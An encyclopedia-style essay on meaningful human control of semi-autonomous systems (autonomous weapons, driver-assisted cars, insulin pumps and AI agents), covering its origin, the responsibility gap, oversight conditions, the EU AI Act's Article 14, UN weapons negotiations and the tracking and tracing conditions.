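# Meaningful human control of semi-autonomous systems and the effort it asks of users

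## Meaningful human control and the demands it places on a user

Meaningful human control is control over a semi-autonomous system that is good enough for others to fairly hold a person responsible for what the system does. Campaigners coined the phrase for weapons in 2013, and engineers, lawyers and philosophers have since applied it to cars, medicine and artificial intelligence. Such control requires somebody to watch the system, learn how it behaves, make choices while it runs and set its goals. People do not always want to do these things, and they do not always do them well.

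A semi-autonomous system does part of a task by itself and depends on a person for the rest. A car with driver assistance can steer and keep its distance on a motorway while the driver watches the road, ready to take over. Many automated insulin pumps, worn by people with diabetes, read a glucose sensor and adjust the dose, but the wearer has to enter meals because food raises blood sugar faster than a dose given after the rise can lower it. An AI agent, a program built on a language model that operates a computer for someone, can search, fill in forms and run commands. At certain steps it may show an approval request, a message asking the user to allow or refuse a proposed action. Companies change which steps require the user's approval. According to *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026), the coding agent Claude Code now starts interactive sessions in a mode where a classifier,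 a separate automatic filter, approves actions in the user's place.

In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen notes that the US Department of Defense reserves the word "semi-autonomous" for weapons that engage targets an operator has selected. Schraagen also reports the researcher David Kaber's objection that the term is a misnomer, because autonomy has no levels and a machine that cannot set its own goals is merely automated. Schraagen proposes calling present systems "boundedly autonomous", since they run alone only inside limits that people have set. The broad sense of "semi-autonomous" holds up reasonably well against Kaber's objection, because it describes how a task is divided between person and machine without claiming that the machine is independent.

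### In, on and off the loop

Engineers and soldiers usually sort such systems by where the person is relative to the "loop" in which a machine senses, selects and acts. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives the standard version for weapons. With a person in the loop, the weapon selects a target and fires only on a human command. With a person on the loop, it selects and fires by itself while an operator oversees it and can override it. With the person out of the loop, it does both without any human input. Wood (2026) calls this last case "off the loop" and defines it slightly differently, as a system that nobody can guide or override after deployment.

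For civilian machines, the labels fit individual functions better than whole devices. A user who must approve an agent's every command is in the loop, and a driver watching a car steer is on the loop. The wearer of an insulin pump is on the loop for background dosing, which they only oversee, but in the loop for meals, when they have to act before the pump covers the meal. The labels also don't indicate how good the person's involvement is. Human Rights Watch recognized this early and counted a weapon as fully autonomous, even with a supervisor on the loop, if the supervision was too limited to make a practical difference.

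### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" dates to April 2013, when Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons and the law, used it in *Killer Robots*, a critique of British policy. The British government had told parliament that weapon systems would always remain under human control. Article 36 welcomed the promise but objected that it excluded almost nothing, because a human sets the mission parameters even for a fully autonomous weapon. A 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had already described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data as "only a small technical step", and as lawful if the system properly assessed the legal principles.

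So the group expanded the phrase to "*meaningful* human control *over individual attacks*" and listed three requirements for it. First, the operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object was suggested as a target, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon. Second, a person must take a positive action to start the attack. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

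Diplomats quickly took to the phrase. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, attribute this partly to its plainness and partly to its "constructive ambiguity", which let states with different positions use the same words. It also let them avoid arguing about what counts as an autonomous weapon. But the ambiguity caused confusion too. In 2014 UNIDIR, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, observed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", so it was no longer clear whether they wanted control over the weapon, its critical functions or each use of it. The UN talks on these weapons have since moved to "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which Wood treats as a new label for the same underlying idea. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack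 of binding treaty* (2026), the talks won a two-year process in November 2026 but no mandate for a binding treaty.

### The responsibility gap

Meaningful human control is meant to address a worry about blame. A responsibility gap occurs when a system causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. Human Rights Watch considered who might be held responsible for an unlawful killing by a fully autonomous weapon: the commander who deployed it, the programmer, the manufacturer or the robot itself. Holding any of the first three liable would be difficult and arguably unfair, and nobody can punish a robot. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, call this the "accountability gap" and place it first among the motives for demanding meaningful control. Their real-world example is from early in the Iraq War in 2003, when the US Patriot air defence system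 shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots.

The argument applies to more than weapons. People ordinarily excuse someone who could not have foreseen or prevented a harm, and even the maker of a machine that learns from data may be unable to predict a particular action. Appointing someone to take the blame does not solve this problem, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) explain in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. Some forms of liability require only a causal link to the harm, but criminal responsibility typically requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Blaming a person who lacked these is unfair, and the charge may not hold up in court. Someone must therefore have control over the system before they can fairly be held responsible for what it does.

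The idea of meaningful human control spread beyond weapons because the problem is general. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven already considered the 2016 death of a driver whose car, in autonomous mode, misclassified a white truck as a piece of sky. They proposed two conditions meant for cars as well as weapons. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, and the tracing condition requires that its outcomes be traceable to at least one suitable person. Wood lists later work on medicine, driverless vehicles and AI in general. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, treat meaningful control as a principle for all AI systems, made up of human understanding, the power to intervene and traceable responsibility.

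### Why a person's presence is not enough

Horowitz and Scharre describe a person who sits in a room and presses a button to fire a weapon every time a light bulb goes on. A human fires every shot but knows nothing about the targets or the consequences, so Horowitz and Scharre call this control "far from meaningful".

Horowitz and Scharre compare the person with the light bulb to a fighter pilot who launches a missile at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot also presses a button, may have only seconds to decide, and learns everything about the target from sensors and computers. They still count the pilot as being in control, because the pilot combines the sensor readings with other knowledge of the weapon, the likely targets and the situation, and judges whether the shot is lawful. The difference is that the person with the light bulb makes no judgement of their own. Neither haste nor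 dependence on a machine for information explains it, since the pilot is in control despite both.

Article 36 (2016) used the same idea as one of its two premises, arguing that pressing a "fire" button when a computer prompts it, without clarity or awareness, is not control in any substantive sense. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add less obvious failures. A person may be able to influence one part of a process but not the part that matters morally. Another may understand what is going wrong but have no option that would change it. Others may lack the psychological capacity to respond in the circumstances, or have a false picture of what the machine can do. A user who clicks "allow" on every approval request from an AI agent is in the loop in much the same sense as the person with the light bulb.

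### Attention, understanding, decisions and disclosure

A user is anyone who directs a system, and an operator is a user whom an organisation has trained or appointed to do so. Either may have to supply four things.

Attention is the most familiar demand on the user. Supervision means watching a running system to correct, approve or stop what it does, and it is most of the job for the driver of a self-steering car.

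The work of understanding a system comes largely before use. The user needs to know what it does, where it fails and what it will treat as normal. US defence policy, as Wood quotes it, requires autonomous weapons to be readily understandable to trained operators. People who buy a car or use an AI agent often have no comparable training, and learn the system's limits from a manual or by encountering them during use.

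Decisions are the choices a system leaves to its user, and designers have considerable freedom over how many to leave. Liu and Xu propose basing this on the stakes. Under their scheme, an AI system may decide alone in routine work such as data entry, needs human supervision when it moderates online content, and serves only as a support tool when it controls a surgical robot.

Disclosure means giving a system information about oneself, by entering it or by being observed. The pump wearer discloses a meal, for example, and the user of an agent discloses a goal and often the contents of a mailbox.

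A person can to some extent substitute one of these kinds of effort for another. Someone who tells an agent at the outset to spend no more than a certain sum and to delete nothing has disclosed a little more and can answer fewer approval requests later. The driver of the self-steering car cannot make this substitution, because no instruction given at the start of a journey replaces looking at the road.

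### Two directions of information

Writers on control have given far more thought to the information a user gets from a system than to the information the system gets from the user. The user gets displays, warnings, status reports and explanations, and the system receives goals, limits, plans and bodily data. The first of Article 36's three requirements concerns what the operator and the planners must know, as does Horowitz and Scharre's standard of sufficient information to judge whether an attack is lawful. The Defense Department's rules, in Wood's summary, also call for transparent feedback to the user on the system's status.

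Weapons also need information from people. Schraagen gives the example of close-in defence systems on ships, which fire automatically at incoming threats whose speed and angle of approach fall between limits that operators have entered. But a military strike follows a targeting process in which hundreds of people may spend months turning a commander's intentions into parameters. Someone wearing an insulin pump has to notice that a meal is coming, estimate it and enter it, alone and several times a day. This may be why the flow of information from user to system looks like a detail in the weapons literature but is a central difficulty in consumer products.

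In a thought experiment of Wood's, an office thermostat measures how warm its owner feels and adjusts the room to suit. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat lowers the temperature. But a colleague coming to a meeting that day has a medical condition and may fall ill in a cold room. Every sensor works, and a better display would not have helped, because the owner's reason for keeping the room warm never reached the thermostat. Wood concludes that the thermostat remains under meaningful control and that the owner has forgotten an obligation. Anyone who thinks control requires the machine to respond to its owner's reasons will be less comfortable with that conclusion.

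### Effort cost and privacy cost

Supplying information to a system places two burdens on the user. The first is effort, meaning the time, attention and thought that the user spends to supply information or a decision. The second is the loss of privacy, or the fear of losing it, when someone collects information about the user.

*Envisioning Audio Augmented Reality in Everyday Life* (2026) is a study of attitudes to devices that alter the sounds a person hears. Many participants wanted manual control. Others did not want to "bother" with setting the device up and constantly adjusting it, and hoped for a system that would learn their preferences once and then "just work". Privacy was also a common concern. Participants were considering whether they would want the technology, so their opinions are weak evidence of how people would use it day to day.

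Protecting one's privacy takes effort. In *PrivWeb* (2025), a study of privacy protection for AI agents that browse the web, all participants wanted control over their data, but finer control took more mental work. Clear labels and simple risk levels made the decisions quicker. Some participants had nonetheless resigned themselves to losing their privacy. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* audited 30 AI products from 18 companies and found that only 6 let users opt out of having people review their data. Even where a control existed, users often could not tell what it did by default.

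A system with more information about its user's aims can follow them more closely, which strengthens the case for saying that the user controls it. But entering that information takes effort. Letting the system collect it by observation reduces the user's privacy, and limiting the observation takes effort too. If the user does none of this, the system runs on defaults and guesses, although the user is still formally in charge.

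### Three views of control

Writers disagree about who should make this effort, and when. Some hold that a person must understand and decide at the moment of action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven focus on whether the system responds to human reasons, which need not involve anyone watching it. Wood, defending some off-the-loop weapons, argues that people can exercise control before use by limiting where, when and against what a system operates. That moves much of the work to designers and to the deployer, the person or organisation that sets those limits.

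Part of this disagreement is about what responsibility requires, which no experiment can settle. Much of the rest depends on facts about people. Requiring a person to decide at the moment of action protects nobody if supervisors cannot keep their attention on a machine that seldom fails. A system can respond to its user's reasons only if users are willing to enter them or be observed, or if designers can infer them from answers to a few well-chosen questions. Limits set in advance are only as good as the deployer's foresight. If the division of work can change safely while a system is running, a user might give close attention at some moments and very little at others, which would make each of the three views easier to put into practice.

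## The view that a person must understand and decide at the moment of action

The first of these views asks the most of the user. A particular person should understand the situation and then choose what happens in it. The strictest versions of this view concern killing. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that individuals and states have a duty not to let a machine begin using lethal force unless a human has judged that the force is morally and legally legitimate in that case. Asaro found this duty implicit in the law of war, which requires soldiers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. The international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell argued in *Banning Autonomous Killing* (2014) that people must make lethal decisions close to the time of the killing, so approval given during the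 weapon's programming would come too early.

Timing matters because the facts can change between an instruction and the strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, gives an example in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). An army uses a civilian bus to move troops, which temporarily makes the bus a lawful target, but the bus is carrying civilians again by the time the strike arrives. The instruction was right when somebody gave it but had become wrong by the time the weapon carried it out. The same problem arises when a soldier surrenders. Somebody watching at the time might notice the change, though a person who sees only a blurred image on a screen might not.

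Another reason is responsibility. In a statement to UN talks in March, Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, argued that meaningful responsibility requires meaningful human control, and that users' "functional understanding" of a system is a key part of such control. On this view, someone who knew how the weapon behaved, saw what it was about to do and let it proceed has no excuse. Asaro's argument also appeals to the victim's rights to life and due process, and someone killed by a machine before any person has considered them has had no process.

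### How far the Red Cross and the campaigners go

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Stop Killer Robots both want binding limits on autonomous weapons, but neither goes as far as Asaro. In its working paper, the ICRC proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. Other autonomous weapons could target only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships, because a tank is unlikely to become a civilian object before the strike. The proposal would not require a human decision on each attack, so a weapon could select a tank by itself if people had been able to anticipate and limit the weapon's effects.

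So the ICRC in effect insists that a human choose the target when the target is a person. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a serious risk of hitting civilians, the wounded or soldiers who are surrendering. It also worries that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of these weapons.

Stop Killer Robots also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. According to *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026), it wants a second ban on autonomous weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restrictions on other autonomous systems. The second ban would make a weapon's legality depend on whether people can control it, so a weapon that hits only tanks could still be banned if its operators could not understand or stop it.

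### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) offers the most exact account of what the person must be like. It starts from the idea that people oversee AI systems to reduce risks, and argues that an overseer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions. One of its examples, a factory robot with a stop button, can illustrate all four. Suppose a supervisor watches the robot as it works next to people on an assembly line.

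Causal power means that the person can affect what happens. The supervisor has it if the button halts the robot, but if the button is broken, they have only a "pseudo-option" and cannot prevent the accident.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well in it. The supervisor has to notice that the arm is swinging towards a worker, know that the button will stop it, and have some idea of how a sudden halt affects the rest of the line, but doesn't need to know everything about the robot.

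The third condition is self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it through. A supervisor may lack it after hardly sleeping, or during a shift so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. Sterz and colleagues' example of such a shift is overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles. Self-control does not require long deliberation. If the supervisor sees the arm milliseconds away from a colleague and slams the button by reflex, Sterz and colleagues count that as a real decision, although they concede in a note that one could call it a mere jolt.

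The last condition is fitting intentions, which means that the person wants to do the job properly. A supervisor does not meet it if they see the danger but let the robot run because stopping it would cost them a production bonus. Sterz and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a racist oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

On their account, the first three conditions are together enough for moral responsibility, so effectiveness amounts to responsibility plus fitting intentions. The supervisor with the bonus is therefore fully responsible for the injury despite having been useless as a safeguard. This shows a weakness in defining meaningful human control by whether anyone can fairly be blamed for a harm, since such control does not guarantee that the person who has it will prevent the harm.

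Sterz and colleagues count reversing a faulty decision later or adjusting the system's settings as oversight, so they do not require a human decision before every action. They also deliberately leave "sufficient" vague in their definitions, since a stop button may be enough for a robot but irrelevant to an admissions tool. But if a person must decide at the moment of action, that person must meet all four conditions at that moment, which is much harder to arrange than meeting them at some point during the week.

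### What the person has to put in

Users must make much of this effort before their shift begins. Sterz and colleagues recommend training that exposes people to the system's errors, because this can help them recognise such errors in real use. Knowledge of the field also helps. A doctor with long experience of a disease is better able to notice when a machine has misdiagnosed it, and a short course cannot replace that experience.

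Attention is harder to supply, because people have little reason to monitor a good machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself. Sterz and colleagues point out that this bias is especially likely when a system works well, since it is then rational to direct one's attention elsewhere. If nothing goes wrong for a while, people develop what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

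Independent judgement takes time. A person who sees the machine's answer first tends to notice the facts that fit it. One remedy is to have them form their own view before they see the output, but then they do the work the machine was meant to spare them. Forcing people to think about a case before they decide also seems to make them like the system less. And an overseer who has to file a report after every override may let a bad output stand to avoid the report.

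Time pressure in war can be extreme. In Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*, the security researcher Jean-Marc Rickli puts the American rate of attack in this year's war against Iran at up to 1,000 targets a day. One person reviewing all of them without sleep would have less than a minute and a half for each. An army can divide the work among many reviewers, but each would need the training, the information and the attention. In the same article, the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde asks what kind of supervision would ensure that operators exercise their own judgement rather than rubber-stamp the machine's recommendations.

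### The weapons negotiations

Diplomats have tried to write some of these demands into an international text. The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked on it from 2024 to 2026 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use of these weapons lawful.

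The draft listed ways for states to secure human control. A human must assess the legal obligations. Those responsible for using the weapon must be able to anticipate and control its effects, partly through limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. The weapon must not significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention. Someone must be able to deactivate it in time, or it must be able to disable itself. Operators should get training, instructions and an interface they can understand, so that they know what the weapon can and cannot do in the expected circumstances. States should take measures against automation bias.

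That is a fair amount of preparation, but none of it obliges an operator to approve a particular attack. The draft defined these weapons as ones that identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, so a duty to intervene each time would have banned the whole category. In Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asks delegates a question the draft left open, which is whether "context-appropriate" accepts that people may sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the system selects a target. O'Connell's position implies that the answer must be no.

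Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that the December draft also replaced "user" with "operator" in the definition. A user could be a commander who set the weapon's limits days earlier, whereas "operator" more naturally suggests the person running it. On that reading, a weapon counts as autonomous when that person does not intervene, however carefully others planned the mission. The draft added that a weapon still falls within the definition if an operator sets its target parameters. By September the wording had changed again, to "a human being operating the system", which the lawyer Aurel Sari quotes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). This phrase describes what somebody is doing, whatever their job title.

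The chair, in den Bosch, also explained which human choices of target count. According to the automatic UN transcript, the chair distinguished a specific group of targets that the attackers have picked out, such as a particular formation, from a category within which the system chooses what to hit. A weapon that chooses within a category still meets the definition. Asaro's demand rests on a similar distinction between approving a category and judging a case.

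The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the report affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. But in the last days Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes that weakened it, and the final version dropped the references to ethics and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Most of these concern what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. The ICRC had urged states to keep the requirement of predictable and reliable targeting, which it thought essential to making human control meaningful.

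A smaller edit also weakened the requirement for understanding. The December draft required states to ensure that people understand the weapons' capabilities and limitations. On 3 September the chair explained, in the transcript of the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the revised text required only that the capabilities and limitations *can* be understood. This is a sensible concession to human limits. It also shifts the requirement from the operator to the machine and its manual, so a state would no longer be in breach if an operator never read the manual.

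Shortly before the adoption, Turkey's delegate stated that references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond the existing law of war, according to the UN transcript. The delegate said these references should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, and added that the text leaves room for autonomous functions within limits that a human has already authorised. Russia went further a week later. According to the transcript of the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate called human control important for compliance with the law but left its forms and methods to each state. Austria, which wanted humans always to remain in control, regretted the deletions but accepted the report as a basis for negotiation.

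In October, states at the UN General Assembly voted 163 to five for negotiating further rules, with the United States, Russia and Israel among the five, according to allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons*. Such a vote does not bind a treaty body that works by consensus. At the Review Conference in Geneva in November, some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, so the members launched the two-year process to "develop" an instrument instead. The experts may recommend that it become a binding protocol, A News reports, but no state has committed to one. Currently, no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons obliges a soldier to understand and decide before such a weapon fires.

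### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Civilian rules are more developed. The European Union's 2024 AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, which include many that companies use for hiring and some in medical devices, but it excludes systems that serve only military purposes. The first paragraph of Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The second defines the aim of this oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The third requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to build in suitable oversight measures or identify ones for the deployer to put in place.

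The fourth paragraph lists what those measures must enable the overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. A recruiter whose software ranks job applicants shows what each item involves:

- (a) The recruiter must be able to understand what the software can and cannot do, and to monitor it for faults. They might need to know that it handles unusual careers badly.
- (b) They must be able to stay aware of their own automation bias when they read the ranking.
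- (c) They must be able to interpret the output correctly, for example by knowing whether a score of 80 means a strong candidate or only one who resembles past employees.
- (d) They must be able to disregard or reverse a ranking, or decide not to use the software at all.
- (e) They must be able to interrupt the software with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Sterz and colleagues match items (a) and (c) to epistemic access, and items (d) and (e) to causal power and self-control. Item (b) touches on both epistemic access and self-control. Fitting intentions have almost no counterpart in the list, because the law mostly regulates conduct rather than motives. Sterz and colleagues also find the list uneven, because it includes something as concrete as a stop button but leaves "properly understand" vague. It names automation bias, which is only one of many ways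 human judgment can go wrong. It does not mention the system's input, although the recruiter may need to see that the software misread a CV to know that its score is worthless.

These four paragraphs require that oversight be possible, but they don't require anyone to carry it out. The recruiter must be able to overrule the system's ranking but may accept every ranking it produces. Article 26 goes a little further by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Only the fifth paragraph of Article 14 comes close to the view that a person must decide each time. It covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, and forbids the deployer to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The Act lets lawmakers waive this rule for policing, migration, border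 control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

As adopted, the Act applied Article 14 to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in products such as medical devices a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the original dates may not determine whether the article applies to a given system in December 2026.

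### The objection that no such person exists

Critics of this view doubt that anyone can do what it requires, which is to be well trained, stay alert through hours in which nothing happens, react quickly, judge independently of the machine's suggestion and be eager to intervene when necessary. Sterz and colleagues report the main evidence for this doubt. People often miss a system's errors because they rely on it too much, and at other times they override correct outputs because they trust it too little. The critic they cite most, Ben Green, reviewed 41 policy documents on human oversight. He objects that governments prescribe oversight without evidence that humans can provide it, and that the prescription may then legitimise flawed systems. Human oversight also relies on human judgement to catch an AI system's mistakes, although organisations often buy such systems because human judgement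 is faulty.

The evidence is mixed. Sterz and colleagues also cite studies in which operators did catch a machine's errors, and they describe a design that requires less of people. The system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a probability chosen in advance. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it alone. Otherwise, a person picks from the set. On certain tasks, this produced more accurate decisions than letting the person choose any answer. But the design works partly by giving up the principle that a person decides every case.

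Holders of the view can accept the evidence that people supervise systems poorly and still argue that a system nobody can supervise properly should not be used. Stop Killer Robots' proposed ban on weapons beyond meaningful control would put this argument into law, and the recruiter's power under Article 14 to decide against using the software is a mild version of it. The argument is consistent, and it puts the burden on whoever wants to field the machine, which is arguably where it belongs. Green's proposal would help to enforce it, since an organisation would have to show that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so.

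The strength of the reply depends on what happens if the machine stays off. Without a weapon that targets people, soldiers choose the targets themselves or do not attack, and campaigners accept either. A ship under missile attack is a harder case, because there may be no time for anyone to decide about each missile, and switching off the defence could kill the crew. The ICRC's proposal avoids this difficulty by allowing autonomous fire at missiles. The reply is weakest for an insulin pump. No wearer can understand and approve every small adjustment through the night, and a wearer who gave up the pump for that reason would have to manage the doses by hand, with more effort and while half asleep.

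## The view that the system must respond to human reasons

If blood sugar drops while the wearer is asleep, a good insulin pump cuts the dose without the wearer's approval. It does what the wearer would want because its designers built it around the wearer's reason for using it, which is to stay well. On the account of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, this could amount to meaningful human control even if nobody is watching. It depends on whether the pump's behaviour would change if the relevant human reasons changed, and on whether some person understands the pump and their own responsibility for it.

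### Guidance control

The account starts from a theory of free will. In 1998 the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that to be responsible for an ordinary action, a person needs "guidance control", which depends on the mental process that led to the action.

First, that process must respond to reasons. In a fairly wide range of circumstances, the person would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. Someone with agoraphobia may see a stranger in the street who needs help, know that they ought to go out, and find it almost impossible. We excuse them because they would not have gone out even for a strong reason.

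Second, the process must be the person's own. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons very well, but the reasons belong to whoever did the brainwashing. To own a process, a person must believe, on proper evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for the effects. A person can own even a foolish process. Someone who knowingly leaves an important question to chance by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result.

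Fischer and Ravizza do not think responsibility requires a special power to escape the causes of one's own behaviour. This lets Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process through which people act, and apply to the person and machine together the requirements that Fischer and Ravizza apply to a mind. If responsibility depended on a power that only humans have, handing any decision to a machine might end it.

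### Nozick's test and the tracking condition

A machine can do the right thing by luck, so good results do not prove that it responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven address this problem with Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a tennis fan sees Federer serving for the Wimbledon title against Nadal and switches off the television, sure that Federer has won. But rain has stopped play, and the broadcaster is showing last year's final between the same players. The match later resumes and Federer wins. The fan's belief is true and reasonable, but it is not knowledge, because the fan would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. Nozick therefore adds two tests for knowledge, that the person would not believe the claim if it were false and would believe it if it were true.

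In a similar case from image recognition, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, and it sorted new pictures correctly. But most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the program had learned to detect snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this test twice. The system must register the facts that matter, so a weapon has to detect children near the target when, and only when, they are there. It must also respond to what people would want given those facts, so the weapon has to stop the attack if the children's presence gives the commander a reason to call it off. Their tracking condition is that a system must demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however much software lies between the person and the effect. The system need not understand those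 reasons. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022) compare tracking to the mercury in a thermometer, which rises and falls with the temperature but stays still when only the humidity changes.

Wood's office thermostat fails this test because it would have cooled the room whether or not the colleague who could fall ill was coming. On the tracking account, the obligation that Wood says the owner forgot was a relevant reason, and the thermostat could not respond to it.

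### The tracing condition and the duty to check beforehand

Tracking alone does not make anyone responsible, since a machine might respond to excellent reasons that nobody will answer for. The second condition, tracing, adapts Fischer and Ravizza's idea of ownership. It is modeled on the case of a drunk driver, who cannot control the car at the time of the crash but is to blame because of an earlier decision to drink.

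For a machine, at least one person involved in its design or use must meet two requirements. They must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to see that others may fairly hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Then nobody meets both requirements, and there is a responsibility gap.

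Tracing also does not make the use of a system morally right. A commander who knowingly launches an unlawful attack with a weapon that cannot comply with the law of war has meaningful control of the weapon and is therefore culpable.

Tracing responsibility back to an earlier moment gives users a duty at that moment. Van den Hoven had already described this duty for pilots. Modern airliners carry systems that swerve to avoid a collision, and pilots normally defer to them in a split-second emergency but can override them. Before taking charge of such an aircraft, a pilot should check whether it will let them do what they ought to do, or have somebody else check. If a pilot could have done this but did not, and the system then prevents them from avoiding a collision, they may be responsible for the crash even though they could no longer prevent it.

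No pilot can inspect everything, so each relies on engineers, mechanics and inspectors. Designers therefore have a matching duty to build the system so that users can check it without undue difficulty. If designers fail in this duty and the pilot is not at fault, responsibility may trace back to the designers instead.

The check can be a lot of work. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of six things a general should consider before deploying an autonomous weapon. They include whether staff could deactivate it at once, whether the enemy could take over its software and how well the people monitoring it are trained. A general has staff to help with this, but a car buyer has only a manual and perhaps a test drive. For consumer products, most of this work should probably fall to the designer. For instance, users of an AI agent can find out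 beforehand whether a payment is reversible only if the maker states this clearly or offers a trial run.

### From getting home safely to braking now

"Responding to human reasons" is still vague, because a person has many reasons at once. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, try to order these reasons, using the example of cars that can switch between manual and automated driving. They begin with the psychologist John Michon's division of driving into planning the trip, choosing manoeuvres, and operating the wheel and pedals. They think Michon's model makes control too easy to achieve, because a driver might count as in control merely for choosing the destination, without understanding how the car gets there.

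Mecacci and Santoni de Sio add an idea from the philosophy of action, that one movement can have many correct explanations. A driver turns right to leave the motorway, but also to get home, to go to bed early and to do well at work the next day. They arrange such reasons on a scale according to how closely they influence what the system does. Immediate reasons, such as the intention to brake now, are simple and usually close in time to the action. Distant ones, such as the plan to get home safely, are more complex and take effect through the immediate ones. The laws and values of a society are more distant than the driver's own plans. The scale depends only on this order, not on the time between reason and action, so a driver on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars has an immediate reason to avoid a crater even though the vehicle turns about 14 minutes later.

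The scale helps explain the 2016 crash in which a Tesla failed to distinguish a white truck from the sky. The car responded well to immediate reasons. If the driver had braked in time, it would have stopped. But it could not respond by itself to the driver's more distant aim of arriving alive. Besides missing the truck, it did not detect that the driver was in no position to take over, so it did not slow down and pull into the emergency lane after the driver ignored its warnings. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more human intervention does not always mean more control. A car with better automation could have served the driver's reasons better, and so would have been more fully under human control.

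They offer two rules as an example of such a design. A car should respond to an immediate reason only if it does not conflict with a more distant one, and among the reasons that pass this test it should follow the most immediate. In one story, Lucy insists on driving herself home through fog. The car lets her until it has to swerve around a wreck she has not seen. It overrides her because steering straight ahead conflicts with her plan to get home safely. In the other, John reaches the same wreck and wants to drive on. His car disables the wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to get out and help, because the legal duty to rescue is more distant than his plan to go home.

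The rules are too simple to build into a car as they stand, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that other policies could give drivers more freedom. A reason's distance on the scale is also a poor guide to its importance. A driver who decides on the way home to visit a friend has an immediate intention that conflicts with an older plan, and under the first rule the car would not turn until it registered the change of plan.

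### Who has to supply the reasons

On this view, the user no longer has to watch the system constantly. A train passenger chooses where and when to go but not the speed or the track, and few people would say the trip is outside human control. But a train needs very little information about its passengers, whereas a car meant to serve its driver's plans needs information about those plans. Somebody has to state them or the system has to infer them from what the driver does, so part of the effort shifts from supervising the car to revealing the plans.

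Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human and relevant. The reasons need not be the user's, and may be those of designers, programmers or lawmakers. Both writers expect an automated car to follow all the traffic rules and some of the unwritten conventions of the road, but not one driver's private interpretation of them. Engineers can also reduce the number of reasons a car must handle by changing the road. If automated cars have separate lanes, neither the car nor its driver has to work out how to treat a cyclist.

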